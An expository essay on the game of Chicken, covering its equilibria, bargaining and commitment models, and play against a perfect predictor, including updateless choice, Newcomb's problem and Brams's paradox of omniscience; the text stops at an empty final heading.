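# The Game of Chicken in Bargaining Theory When the Opponent Is a Predictor of Unknown Type

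## The game of Chicken and its equilibria

Chicken is a game for two players in which each wants the other to give way and both fare worst if neither does. Political scientists and economists use it to model conflicts in which a clash would ruin both sides, and biologists use the same game, under another name, to model fights between animals. It can also be used to study whether a player should threaten never to give way to an opponent who can foresee the player's policy but might not care about a crash. The threat succeeds without harm to the player if the opponent foresees it and yields to avoid a crash, but it leads to a crash if the opponent drives on regardless. Comparing these outcomes first requires an understanding of the ordinary game, in which two drivers choose at the same moment and neither can foresee the other's choice.

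In the usual story, two drivers speed towards each other on a road too narrow for both. Each can dare (hold course) or swerve. A driver's best outcome is to dare while the other swerves. The second best is for both to swerve, since then neither has backed down alone. Swerving while the other dares is worse, and if both dare they crash, which is far worse than any other outcome.

### Where the game comes from

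Chicken entered political argument during the nuclear standoff of the 1950s. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, Bertrand Russell (1959) used it to criticise brinkmanship, the practice of pushing a dispute towards war so that the other side backs down, which he associated with the American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. He described two very fast cars driving towards each other along a white line, and considered this a sport for "youthful degenerates". In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" and argued that irrational conduct, or the expectation of it, can bring a rational advantage. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books likened his account of escalation to the adolescents' game. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed brinkmanship as the manipulation of a risk that both sides share and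 neither fully controls. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) applied Schelling's idea in a numerical model of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggests that the crisis came very close to the brink. Biologists arrived at the same game separately. "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), by John Maynard Smith and George Price, presented an early form of what is now called the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource and each either fights (Hawk) or only makes a display (Dove).

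The driving game is simpler than the crises it models because each driver decides only once, while a government in a crisis can raise the danger gradually and watch how the other side reacts.

### The payoffs

Game theorists use a number, called a utility or payoff, to represent how good an outcome is for a player. In the table, Alice is the driver whose choice we are studying, and her payoff comes first in each cell.

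| | Opponent swerves | Opponent dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −ε, −ε | −1, 0 |
| **Alice dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

The payoffs follow an example in *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which compares Alice's options using 0 for a win, −1 for giving way and −10 for a crash. The example also has a quantity ε (epsilon) between 0 and 1. Here, −ε is the payoff when both swerve, which makes that outcome worse than winning but better than giving way, as in the story. The worked numbers below use ε = 1/2. It doesn't matter that no payoff is above zero, because adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of that player's decisions.

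A rational player's choice is harder to predict in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, anyone who knows that a prisoner is rational and cares only about their own prison term can conclude that this prisoner will confess. In Chicken, Alice cannot predict her opponent's choice from his preferences alone, because he does best to dare if she swerves and to swerve if she dares.

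Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in that crashing is worse than swerving when the other driver dares. Suppose the payoff from a crash were −0.75 for each driver instead of −10. Daring would then be better than swerving whether the other driver swerved (0 against −1/2) or dared (−0.75 against −1). Both would dare and get −0.75, although both could have had −1/2 by swerving, so the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

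### Beliefs and best responses

Since Alice does not know what her opponent will do, she has to weigh the possibilities. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let q be the probability, in her judgement, that the opponent dares. Then:

- expected utility of daring = −10q
- expected utility of swerving = −q − ε(1 − q)

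Alice's best response is whichever action has the higher expected utility. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for q gives a threshold of ε/(9 + ε), and she should dare if q is below it and swerve if q is above it. With ε = 1/2, the threshold is 1/19, or a little over 5 percent. This is because daring gives Alice 1/2 more than swerving if the opponent swerves, but 9 less if he dares. The possible loss is eighteen times the possible gain, so daring is better only if the opponent is more than eighteen times as likely to swerve as to dare.

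Alice's q is a prior probability before she observes anything in the game and a posterior probability once she has seen some evidence. She gets the posterior by updating the prior according to how likely the evidence was on each hypothesis. Suppose her prior for the opponent daring is 1/20, and she believes that 80 percent of drivers who are going to dare accelerate at the start, while only 20 percent of those who are going to swerve do. Out of 1,000 such opponents, she would expect 50 to dare, 40 of them accelerating, and 950 to swerve, 190 of them accelerating. Of the 230 who accelerate, 40 dare, so if her opponent accelerates, her posterior is 4/23, or about 17 percent. If he does not accelerate, it falls to 10 in 770, or 1/77. Her prior was just under the threshold of 1/19 and favoured daring, but seeing him accelerate raises the probability above the threshold, so she should swerve.

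A policy specifies an action for each situation the player might reach. Alice's best policy here is to swerve if the opponent accelerates and dare if he does not. Before the start, its expected utility is −0.235, compared with −0.5 for always daring and −0.525 for always swerving. She would drive the same way whether she adopted this policy the night before or made no plan and worked out her best action after seeing how the opponent starts. The two methods agree because the opponent's behaviour does not depend on her plan. They may disagree if the opponent can predict her plan and adjust to it.

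### Equilibria

The opponent, treated so far only as a source of uncertainty, is also reasoning about Alice, so an account of the game should fit both players. The standard tool is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the other. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, explains it as a principle of "no regrets", since neither player would wish to have chosen differently after seeing what the other did.

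Chicken has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random. They are the two cells of the table in which one driver dares and the other swerves. The driver who dares gets 0 and would get −1/2 by swerving, while the driver who swerves gets −1 and would get −10 by daring, so neither can do better by switching alone. The other two cells are not equilibria. If both dare, either driver would gain 9 by swerving, and if both swerve, either would gain 1/2 by daring.

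A New Statesman article on Chicken as a Cold War metaphor reports that game theorists predicted both drivers would swerve, because humiliation is preferable to death. Swerving is the cautious choice, since it guarantees a driver at least −1, while daring risks −10. But both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium. If Alice were confident that her opponent would swerve out of caution, her best response would be to dare, and her opponent could reason the same way about her.

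There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers randomise, a mixed equilibrium. Alice will leave her choice to chance only if daring and swerving have the same expected utility for her, and they do when her opponent dares with probability exactly ε/(9 + ε). The payoffs are the same for both, so the identical condition holds for him. In the mixed equilibrium each driver dares with probability 1/19, independently of the other, with these results:

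| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both swerve | 324/361 (about 90 percent) |
| Exactly one swerves | 36/361 (about 10 percent) |
| Crash | 1/361 (about 0.3 percent) |

Each driver's expected utility is −10/19, or about −0.53. The cautious prediction is nearly right about what usually happens, but the equilibrium requires each driver to dare occasionally, because if neither ever did, each would want to start.

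If each driver lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, each would dare with probability 1/199, and they would crash about once in 40,000 meetings. Making a crash ten times worse would therefore make it more than a hundred times rarer. This is a simple version of the argument for deterrence, and it assumes that drivers calculate correctly and never lose control of the car.

The mixed equilibrium is also hard to accept as a forecast for other reasons. Alice dares at the rate that makes her opponent indifferent between daring and swerving, so her rate depends on his payoffs and not on hers. Suppose he minds a crash less, at −4, while Alice still minds it at −10. In the mixed equilibrium he still dares with probability 1/19, while Alice's probability rises to 1/7, although one would expect the bolder driver to dare more. If he minded a crash less than yielding, he would dare whatever she did, so the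 mixed equilibrium would vanish and Alice would swerve in the only remaining equilibrium.

It is unclear what daring with probability 1/19 means in a race that happens once. Georgiou warns that mixed strategies give a false sense of security in a single-turn game, because they are optimal only on a long-run average. That seems too strong. A utility of −10 is already supposed to include how much a driver minds a small chance of crashing, so the expected-utility calculation applies to one race as well as to a thousand. A more serious difficulty is that Alice is indifferent at the equilibrium, so she has no positive reason to dare with probability 1/19 rather than any other. One can instead read the 1/19 as each driver's belief about how likely the other is to dare.

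The mixed equilibrium is easier to interpret in biology, where no animal has to randomise or hold any beliefs. In the Hawk-Dove game, V is the value of the resource and C is the cost of an escalated fight. When C is greater than V, the stable share of Hawks in the population is V/C. The payoffs used here, with ε = 1/2, are those of a Hawk-Dove game with V = 1 and C = 19, with 1 subtracted from each payoff, so the stable share is one Hawk in nineteen animals. If Hawks become rarer than that, they do better than Doves and their share rises. If they become more common, they fight each other so often that they do worse than Doves, and their share falls.

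### Who yields

Chicken thus has three equilibria. Alice wins in one, her opponent wins in another, and both risk a crash in the mixed one. Because the payoffs are the same for both drivers, any argument from them that Alice should dare applies equally to her opponent, and if both follow it they crash. Only the mixed equilibrium treats the drivers alike. They can do better by adding a coin toss to the game, which both watch, and agreeing that Alice dares on heads and her opponent dares on tails, while the other swerves. Each then expects −1/2 instead of −10/19, and they never crash. Neither has a reason to break the agreement after the toss, since the driver told to swerve knows that the other will dare.

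A difference in role can coordinate the players just as the coin does. When animals contest a territory, the owner usually fights and the intruder retreats, which spares both most of the injuries. In one species of spider, the occupant instead leaves when an intruder arrives. Either custom is stable once it exists, so the game explains why a custom persists but not why that custom arose rather than its opposite.

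Without a coin or a custom to coordinate the drivers, small differences in belief can decide the outcome. If each driver puts the chance that the other will dare at 5 percent, which is below 1/19, both dare and they crash. If each puts it at 6 percent, both swerve. In both cases each driver responds correctly to what they believe, but the result is not an equilibrium. Alice wants her opponent to put the chance that she will dare above 1/19, while she puts the chance that he will dare below it. He does not have to be certain that she will dare, because any probability above 1/19 makes swerving his best response. She therefore has a strong reason to find a way to raise his estimate above 1/19 before the race starts.

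## Chicken as a model of bargaining

Two parties who must agree on how to divide something can be playing Chicken. Suppose Alice and her opponent can share 10 units of a good, but only if their demands total no more than 10. Each demands either 6 or 4 without seeing the other's demand. If one demands 6 and the other 4, both get what they asked for. If both demand 4, they split the remaining 2 units, so each gets 5. If both demand 6, neither gets anything.

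| | Opponent demands 4 | Opponent demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands 4** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Alice demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

Demanding 6 corresponds to daring and demanding 4 to swerving. Subtracting 6 from every payoff and halving the result changes nobody's decisions, and it gives 0 for winning, −1/2 when both give way, −1 for giving way alone and −3 when both demand 6. These are the payoffs of the driving game with a milder crash. For the crash payoff to be −10, each party would have to lose 14 units when the talks fail, as might happen in a long strike or a war.

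Let p be the probability that the opponent demands 6. Alice expects 6(1 − p) from demanding 6 and 4p + 5(1 − p) from demanding 4. The two are equal when p is 1/5, so in the mixed equilibrium each party demands 6 with probability 1/5. Their demands collide 4 percent of the time, and each expects 4.8 units. Both would get 5 if both always demanded 4, but this is not an equilibrium, just as both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium in Chicken.

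### Nash's demand game

The restriction to two demands is artificial. In a game that John Nash introduced in 1953, each party can demand any amount, and both get their demands if the total is feasible. Crawford (2013) explains in *Behavioural Economics* that every division that exactly uses up the good is an equilibrium. If Alice demands 7 and her opponent demands 3, neither can gain by changing their demand, because asking for less yields less and asking for more leaves both with nothing. The same is true of 5 and 5, or 9.9 and 0.1. The two-demand game keeps only two of these equilibria, 6 against 4 and 4 against 6.

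Nash tried to narrow the possible outcomes by supposing that the parties are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are feasible. Asking for a little more then brings a small gain and a small risk of losing everything. The party with the larger share has more to lose and so prefers to ask for a little less, and only the even split is stable when both value the units equally. This argument settles the outcome if the parties are unsure only about how much there is to share, but it is less convincing if they are unsure about each other. Alice may know that exactly 10 units are available and still have no idea whether her opponent will insist on 6. Crawford therefore treats bargaining as a coordination problem, in which the outcome depends mainly on what each party believes the other will accept.

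### The power to bind oneself

If beliefs decide the outcome, a party can gain by changing what the other believes. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the most effective way to do this is often to give up one's own freedom of choice. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he just says so, because she knows what the house is worth to him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it, and the seller would have to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

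In the division game, if Alice has bound herself to demand 6 and her opponent knows it, he can choose only between 4 and nothing. He takes 4, and she gets 6 instead of the 4.8 she could expect in the mixed equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) proved a general result of this kind in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*. In two-player games without certain ties, a player who can commit first, and whose commitment the other player observes, does strictly better than in a fully mixed equilibrium, unless the player's equilibrium strategy was already the one that guarantees the best worst case. The exception does not apply in this game, because the strategy with the best worst case is to demand 4 for certain.

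Schelling's tactic depends on three conditions:

- **The commitment must be irreversible.** The seller could approach the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation.
- **The other side must see it.** A buyer who has secretly made the bet has lost his flexibility and gained nothing, because the seller will hold out for more than he can now afford to pay.
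- **It must come first.** If the parties bargain by letter and an offer becomes binding at the moment of signing, each may sign an incompatible offer before the other's arrives, and then no sale is possible.

Because each side needs to commit first, being unreachable can be an advantage. Someone who cannot receive messages cannot learn of the other side's commitment and so cannot be deterred by it. If the other side knows this, only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

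Real commitments are usually less absolute than the bet. Schelling described union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than the announced figure. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, studied a model in which backing down carries a known penalty that rises with the size of the concession. Each party announces a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, each either sticks to its own or accepts what the other has offered. Suppose both lose 1 unit for every unit they concede. In the pure equilibria they agree at once, and each gets between 3⅓ and 6⅔ of the 10 units. If Alice instead loses 10 units for every unit she concedes, while her opponent still loses 1, she gets between about 8.3 and 9.2. This confirms Schelling's claim that a party can gain by making retreat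 painful for itself, since Alice never incurs the higher penalty.

The theory does not determine who gets to commit first, which Leonardos and Melolidakis consider an unresolved objection to leader-follower analyses of games. Both parties can see the advantage of committing first, so both may hurry to do so, and each may commit before learning of the other's commitment, as in Schelling's example of crossed letters.

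### When commitment leads to disagreement

In Dutta's model, the parties know the costs of backing down and always reach agreement. In Crawford's earlier model (1982), rational parties may fail to agree when these costs are uncertain. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta 2011) gives a simplified version of Crawford's model. The two parties announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns its own cost of backing down, which is either zero or so high that the party is stuck with its demand. Each then decides, again simultaneously, whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. If both accept, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left.

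Suppose each party has a 1/5 chance of being stuck, independently of the other, and that both were going to demand 5. If Alice demands 6 instead, four things can happen:

| Who is stuck | Probability | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 percent | 0 |
| Only Alice | 16 percent | 6 |
| Only her opponent | 16 percent | 5 |
| Neither | 64 percent | 5.5 |

She expects 5.28, more than the 5 she would have had, so the even split is not an equilibrium. Dutta proved that whenever the chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. With a chance of 1/5, there is an equilibrium in which both demand 6, disagree 4 percent of the time and expect 4.8 units each. The mixed equilibrium of the two-demand game has the same figures because a party who is free to back down is indifferent between sticking and yielding when the other is stuck with probability 1/5.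 Uncertainty about costs therefore replaces deliberate randomising.

Weak commitments are more dangerous than strong ones because a party makes an aggressive demand when it will probably be able to retreat, and trouble arises when neither party can. If each party had a 3/5 chance of being stuck, both would be stuck 36 percent of the time. Demanding 6 against 5 would then leave Alice with an expected 3.52, so she would do better to demand 5.

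In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), negotiators can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. The model has two pure equilibria, in each of which one party gets the entire surplus, and one symmetric equilibrium, in which the parties very probably disagree. Suppose, for example, that committing to demand all 10 units costs 0.1, and that two parties who stay flexible split the good evenly. Compared with staying flexible, committing gains a party 4.9 units if the other stays flexible and loses it 0.1 if the other commits. A party is therefore indifferent between the two only if the other commits 98 percent of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium both do so, and they disagree in 96 percent of cases.

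In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, an attempt to commit may fail and leave the party flexible, which rules out the one-sided equilibria where the parties avoid conflict. Suppose attempts succeed 80 percent of the time and Alice's opponent tries to commit to claiming everything. If she stays flexible, she gets 5 units when his attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, for an average of 1 unit. If she also tries, she gets everything when only she succeeds and half when both fail, for an average of 1.8 units, or 1.7 after the cost of trying. She therefore does better by trying, even if she is sure that he is trying too. The same is true for him, so both try, and 64 percent of the time both succeed and the good is lost. In general, the probability of conflict is the square of the chance of success. Both parties trying is the only outcome left once they discard every strategy that is worse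 than some alternative whatever the other does.

This result depends heavily on what a failed attempt means. Dutta objects that it is easy to think of devices that force someone to stick to a demand, but hard to see why a failed device should force someone to back down. If Alice merely discovered that she could retreat at little cost, she would still want to hold out against an opponent who was about to yield. Dutta also shows that disagreement is less general than the two-cost model suggests. When the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both parties face the same cost and observe it almost exactly, they never disagree in equilibrium. A higher demand leaves the other party less to gain from conceding, which makes his commitment firmer and discourages excessive demands. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* tries to relax another assumption of the 2008 model, that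 the parties can attempt to commit only before negotiations begin.

Laboratory subjects have been less aggressive than any of these models would suggest. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of subjects divide 12 euros. One proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing, so 10 euros were at stake. When only the responder could commit in advance to reject low offers, a purely selfish responder should have committed to demand 10. Responders instead committed to demand about half of the money, or slightly more. When both could commit, both chose demands close to an even split, and in the later rounds almost no money was lost to disagreement. The experiment shows that the ability to commit need not lead to conflict when both sides recognise the same division as reasonable.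 Commitments always held, however, so it does not test what happens when they may fail.

### Clashing standards of fairness

An even split is an obvious point of agreement when the parties' situations are alike. When their situations differ, two different divisions may each reasonably be called fair. Suppose Alice can use all 10 units, her opponent can use at most 6⅔, and each values every usable unit equally. If they disagree, both get nothing.

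The Nash bargaining solution, which Nash derived in 1950 from a set of axioms, selects the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Here that is 5 each, since 5 × 5 is 25 while 6 × 4 is only 24. Under the solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, each party's gain is proportional to the most that party could have gained. Alice could have gained 10 and her opponent 6⅔, a ratio of 3 to 2, so she gets 6 and he gets 4.

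The disagreement is about whether the limit on how much the opponent can use should matter. Under Nash's axioms it should not, because he would not have been given more than 6⅔ anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky view is that it should, because someone who stood to gain less gives up less by accepting a smaller share. Neither position is absurd. If Alice sincerely holds the Kalai-Smorodinsky view and her opponent sincerely holds Nash's, she will ask for 6 units and he will ask for 5, for a total of 11. If each would rather have no deal than an unfair one, the talks fail even though neither is bluffing or trying to exploit the other.

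Experiments by Alvin Roth and his collaborators, which Crawford summarises, suggest that this happens in practice. Pairs of subjects bargained over 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 percent chance of a prize. The prize was typically $5 for one subject and $20 for the other. When the subjects did not know each other's prizes, almost all agreed on 50 tickets each. When both knew both prizes, they could also apply a second standard, equal expected winnings, which would give 80 tickets to the subject with the smaller prize so that each could expect $4. Agreements then averaged about halfway between the two standards and varied much more. Across the experiments, between 8 and 33 percent of pairs failed to agree. Failure was most common when both subjects knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

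Roth modelled these failures as a two-by-two demand game in which each subject insists on the standard that favours them or accepts the other. This is Chicken with unequal stakes. In the mixed equilibrium, the subjects disagree about 10 percent of the time if they divide any spare tickets equally, and 22.5 percent of the time if spare tickets go to waste. Both figures lie within the observed range. However, Crawford reports that in a later and more comprehensive experiment, Roth's model did not fully explain how the rate of disagreement varied with the circumstances. The subjects were not simply trying to be fair, since those with the $20 prize often concealed it when they could, which left the even split of tickets as the only standard that both could apply.

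### Settling by lot

Parties who cannot agree on a division may still agree to toss a coin for the larger share, as the two drivers could for the right of way. Each then expects 5 units instead of 4.8. The coin toss is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device recommends an action to each player, and all players do best to follow their own recommendation, given what they can infer from it about what the others will do.

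The device can do more than a coin toss if it recommends actions privately. Suppose it tells both parties to demand 4 with probability 2/3, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen at random, to demand 6 and the other to demand 4. A party told to demand 6 knows that the other will demand 4, and so complies. A party told to demand 4 can infer that the other has a 1/5 chance of demanding 6, which is just enough to make demanding 4 a best response. Each party still expects 5 units, because there are only 10 to share, but they now divide the good evenly two-thirds of the time. If the device recommended 4 to both any more often, a party told to demand 4 would demand 6 instead.

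Nobody has to enforce the recommendations, but both parties have to accept the device. If Alice's opponent ignores the coin, or has already bound himself to demand 6, she gains nothing by winning the toss. Alice herself will refuse a fair toss if she believes that her opponent will demand 6 with a probability below 1/6, because she then expects more than 5 units from demanding 6. She might instead offer a coin weighted in her favour, but then the two of them will be bargaining over the weight.

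In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure for artificial agents that requires everyone's consent. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and then decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the joint plan is binding; otherwise they are all free to act independently. Zhu and colleagues proved that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the division game, both parties could propose to demand 4, and both would accept if they expected only 4.8 otherwise. Alice would still refuse if she were confident that her opponent would back down.

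### What Chicken leaves out

Chicken allows only two demands and ends as soon as the parties have made them. In many negotiations, a party can also make an intermediate offer. If Alice and her opponent could also demand 5, both demanding 5 would be an equilibrium, because a party who asked for 6 instead would get nothing. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) lets each party choose any level of toughness, where being tougher always increases the risk that the talks break down. In this model, the even split is the only equilibrium when the parties are identical, and a party who is more risk-averse than the other gets less.

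Parties can also reject an offer and make another. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, they take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the good by a constant δ (delta) between 0 and 1. If a proposer can secure a fraction x, a responder who refuses can secure x by proposing in the next round, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore offers exactly δx and keeps 1 − δx. Since 1 − δx must equal x, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the responder gets δ/(1 + δ).

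If a round of delay destroys a third of the value, δ is 2/3 and the division is 6 units to 4, as in the two-demand game, but for a different reason. The responder accepts 4 because getting 6 a round later would be worth exactly 4 to him now, not because he fears a collision. When delay destroys almost none of the value, the advantage of proposing first disappears and the division approaches 5 each. If the parties differ in patience, the more patient one does better. A proposer with a δ of 0.9 facing a responder with a δ of 0.8 gets about 7.1 units. In every case they agree immediately.

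Rubinstein's model excludes the threats that make Chicken dangerous. A party may announce that it will refuse anything below 6, but in equilibrium nobody believes a threat that the party would not want to carry out when the time came. Delay returns once parties can bind themselves. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), negotiators can keep bargaining indefinitely, and a commitment lasts for a random length of time. They begin by committing to incompatible offers, then wait, and agree once one side's commitment has lapsed. They lose time rather than the whole good, and the sooner commitments tend to lapse, the more equal the terms. Dutta's related model in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* also has equilibria with delay, in which the parties change their demands gradually. Waiting can also give a party a reputation for stubbornness, so even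 a reasonable party has a motive to hold out.

Chicken is a better model of negotiations with a firm deadline. Crawford points out that if delay does the parties almost no harm until the deadline, the result depends only on the smallest share that each can be induced to accept before time runs out, not on when they agree or what they say beforehand. These two shares play the same role as the demands in Nash's game. If Alice would eventually accept 4, an opponent who knew this in advance could safely hold out for 6.

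## Playing against an opponent who can predict

An opponent who knows what Alice will eventually accept can press her to exactly that point. But if she will not give way, the same knowledge works against him, because he knows that pressing her will end in a crash. The effect is clearest when the opponent is a predictor, meaning that he foresees Alice's policy perfectly and chooses the action that is best for him in response.

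Macé and colleagues have the predictor move first. Alice sees whether he swerves or dares, and then acts. Two letters describe her policy, the first for her action if he swerves and the second for her action if he dares. Under ds, she dares if he swerves and swerves if he dares.

### Alice's four policies

The predictor wants the same things from the race as Alice does, so his payoffs mirror hers. He compares what he would get from each action against the policy he foresees:

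| Alice's policy | Predictor's payoff if he swerves | Predictor's payoff if he dares | His choice | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ss | −1/2 | 0 | dare | −1 |
| ds | −1 | 0 | dare | −1 |
| sd | −1/2 | −10 | swerve | −1/2 |
| dd | −1 | −10 | swerve | 0 |

His choice depends only on the second letter. If Alice would swerve in response to a dare, he can dare safely, and if she would dare, he has to swerve to avoid a crash. When he swerves, the first letter determines her payoff. Under sd, she swerves too and gets 1/2 less than she would by daring. The best policy is dd, which gives her 0, the highest payoff in the game. He swerves because she would dare even if he did, so they never crash.

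### Updateful and updateless choice

Now suppose that Alice makes no plan and decides after seeing the predictor's move. If he has dared, she can swerve and get −1 or dare and get −10, so she swerves. If he has swerved, she dares. She is therefore following ds, whether or not she thinks of it as a policy. The predictor foresees this and dares, and she gets −1 every time.

This Alice is updateful, meaning that she chooses each action using beliefs updated on everything she has observed. She makes no mistake at the moment of choosing. She also swerves under backward induction, the usual method for solving games with successive moves, which works from the last choice back to the first. Planning ahead made no difference against the drivers who might accelerate at the start of the race, but it can matter against the predictor, whose behaviour depends on her plan.

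An updateless Alice evaluates whole policies from the standpoint she had before the game began, and then follows the best one whatever she sees. In symbols, she picks the policy σ that maximises

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) u(o)

where u(o) is her utility for outcome o, and p(σ → o) is the probability she gave that outcome at the outset, supposing that she has policy σ. Against a perfect predictor each policy leads to one outcome with probability 1, so the four values of U are the payoffs in the last column of the table, and she chooses dd.

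The name "updateless" is slightly misleading, because an updateless player can still respond to evidence. Alice's best policy, judged by her prior, was to swerve if the opponent accelerates and dare otherwise, so her move depends on what she observes. But she does not treat an observation as a reason to abandon that policy.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have long argued about Newcomb's paradox, which has a similar structure. William Newcomb of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory devised it, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969 (William Lane Craig, *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, 1987). In the usual version, Alice faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who has never been wrong about her has already put $1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, or left it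 empty if he expected her to take both.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so taking the open box as well adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. The argument for taking only the closed box is that people who do so leave with $1 million, while those who take both leave with $1,000. Alice faces much the same problem after the predictor has dared. He has already moved, and swerving is now better for her by 9 units, but he would not have dared against a driver he predicted would not swerve.

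This game of Chicken differs from Newcomb's problem in two ways. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has done, but in Chicken the better action depends on the predictor's move. Alice also sees that move, whereas she cannot see into the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose Alice had to choose without seeing her opponent's move. If she treats her own choice as evidence about his, then daring indicates that he has swerved and brings 0, while swerving indicates that he has dared and brings −1, so she dares. If she counts only what her choice can cause, her answer depends on what she expects to do, and either expectation is stable. If she expects to dare, she will conclude that he has swerved, which makes daring best. If she expects to swerve, she will conclude that he has dared, which makes swerving best.

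Once Alice has seen her opponent dare, both ways of reasoning lead her to swerve, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about his. Macé and colleagues' version therefore cleanly separates updateful from updateless choice. To get 0, Alice must both treat her choice as evidence and evaluate her policy from before the observation.

### The paradox of omniscience

In Chicken, a player can do worse because they can predict their opponent's move. The political scientist Steven Brams named this the paradox of omniscience. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), he considered a game between an ordinary person and a superior being who knows in advance what the person will do. The person dares, and the superior being foresees this and has to swerve.

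The superior being must really have foresight, and the person must know this. Each player ranks the four outcomes and chooses once. *Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007) also specifies that the players may communicate but cannot make binding agreements, so the person wins without signing or destroying anything.

Whether foresight helps the predictor depends on whether his opponent knows about it. Suppose Alice thinks he is an ordinary driver, so she dares one time in nineteen, as in the mixed equilibrium. If he can foresee each actual choice, he dares the eighteen times she swerves and swerves the one time she dares, for an average payoff of −1/19. Without foresight he would expect −10/19, and he would get −1 if Alice knew about his foresight.

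Few games share this feature. There are 78 games with two players and two actions each, if each player ranks the outcomes without ties and games that differ only in how players and actions are labelled count as one. Brams found the paradox in six of them, including Chicken. In each, the superior being's foresight leads to the person's best outcome and an inferior one for the superior being, and neither player is led there by an action that is better whatever the other does. All six have two pure equilibria, so the person can select between them. In two other games, the person gets only their second-best outcome but still does better than the superior being, even though another outcome would have been better for both.

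Brams thought different rules could rescue the superior being. In his theory of moves, the players start at some outcome and take turns switching actions or staying put. Only the outcome where they stop counts. Suppose both drivers are swerving and Alice switches to daring. Her opponent can respond by daring too. Alice would then switch back to swerving to escape the crash, which gives him his best outcome, so he would stop there. Alice would end up with −1 instead of −1/2, so if she looks ahead, she does not switch. The same reasoning applies to him, so both keep swerving.

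Brams's solution works only if the players can move on from a crash. That may be reasonable for a strike, which the parties can call off after a day, but two cars that have collided cannot resume the race. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. This seems right for a game in which each player chooses once. Brams's new rules produce a different game, so they don't improve the superior being's position in the original one.

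Game theory normally assumes that both players know each other's preferences and strategies, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. A writer in Open raises a more basic doubt about whether an encounter between a human and an omniscient being can fit this assumption. The doubt applies less to the predictor in Chicken, because Alice needs to know only that he foresees her policy and would rather swerve than crash.

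### Demanding nine out of ten

The paradox also arises in bargaining. In 2015, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein discussed an example from Vladimir Slepnev, which *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes in full. A human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human cannot simulate the agent but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, and so writes down 9. The agent predicts this and writes down 1.

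This is Nash's demand game, in which any exact division is an equilibrium, and the human picks a very favourable one. Asking for all 10 would be less safe, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and so would have no reason to write 0.

Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. The agent in their example loses even though it follows updateless decision theory, because it predicts the demand the human has settled on and only responds to it. Being updateless helps a player whose opponent predicts its policy and takes that policy as given, but it is much less clear how it helps the player making the prediction.

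### Predictors who make mistakes

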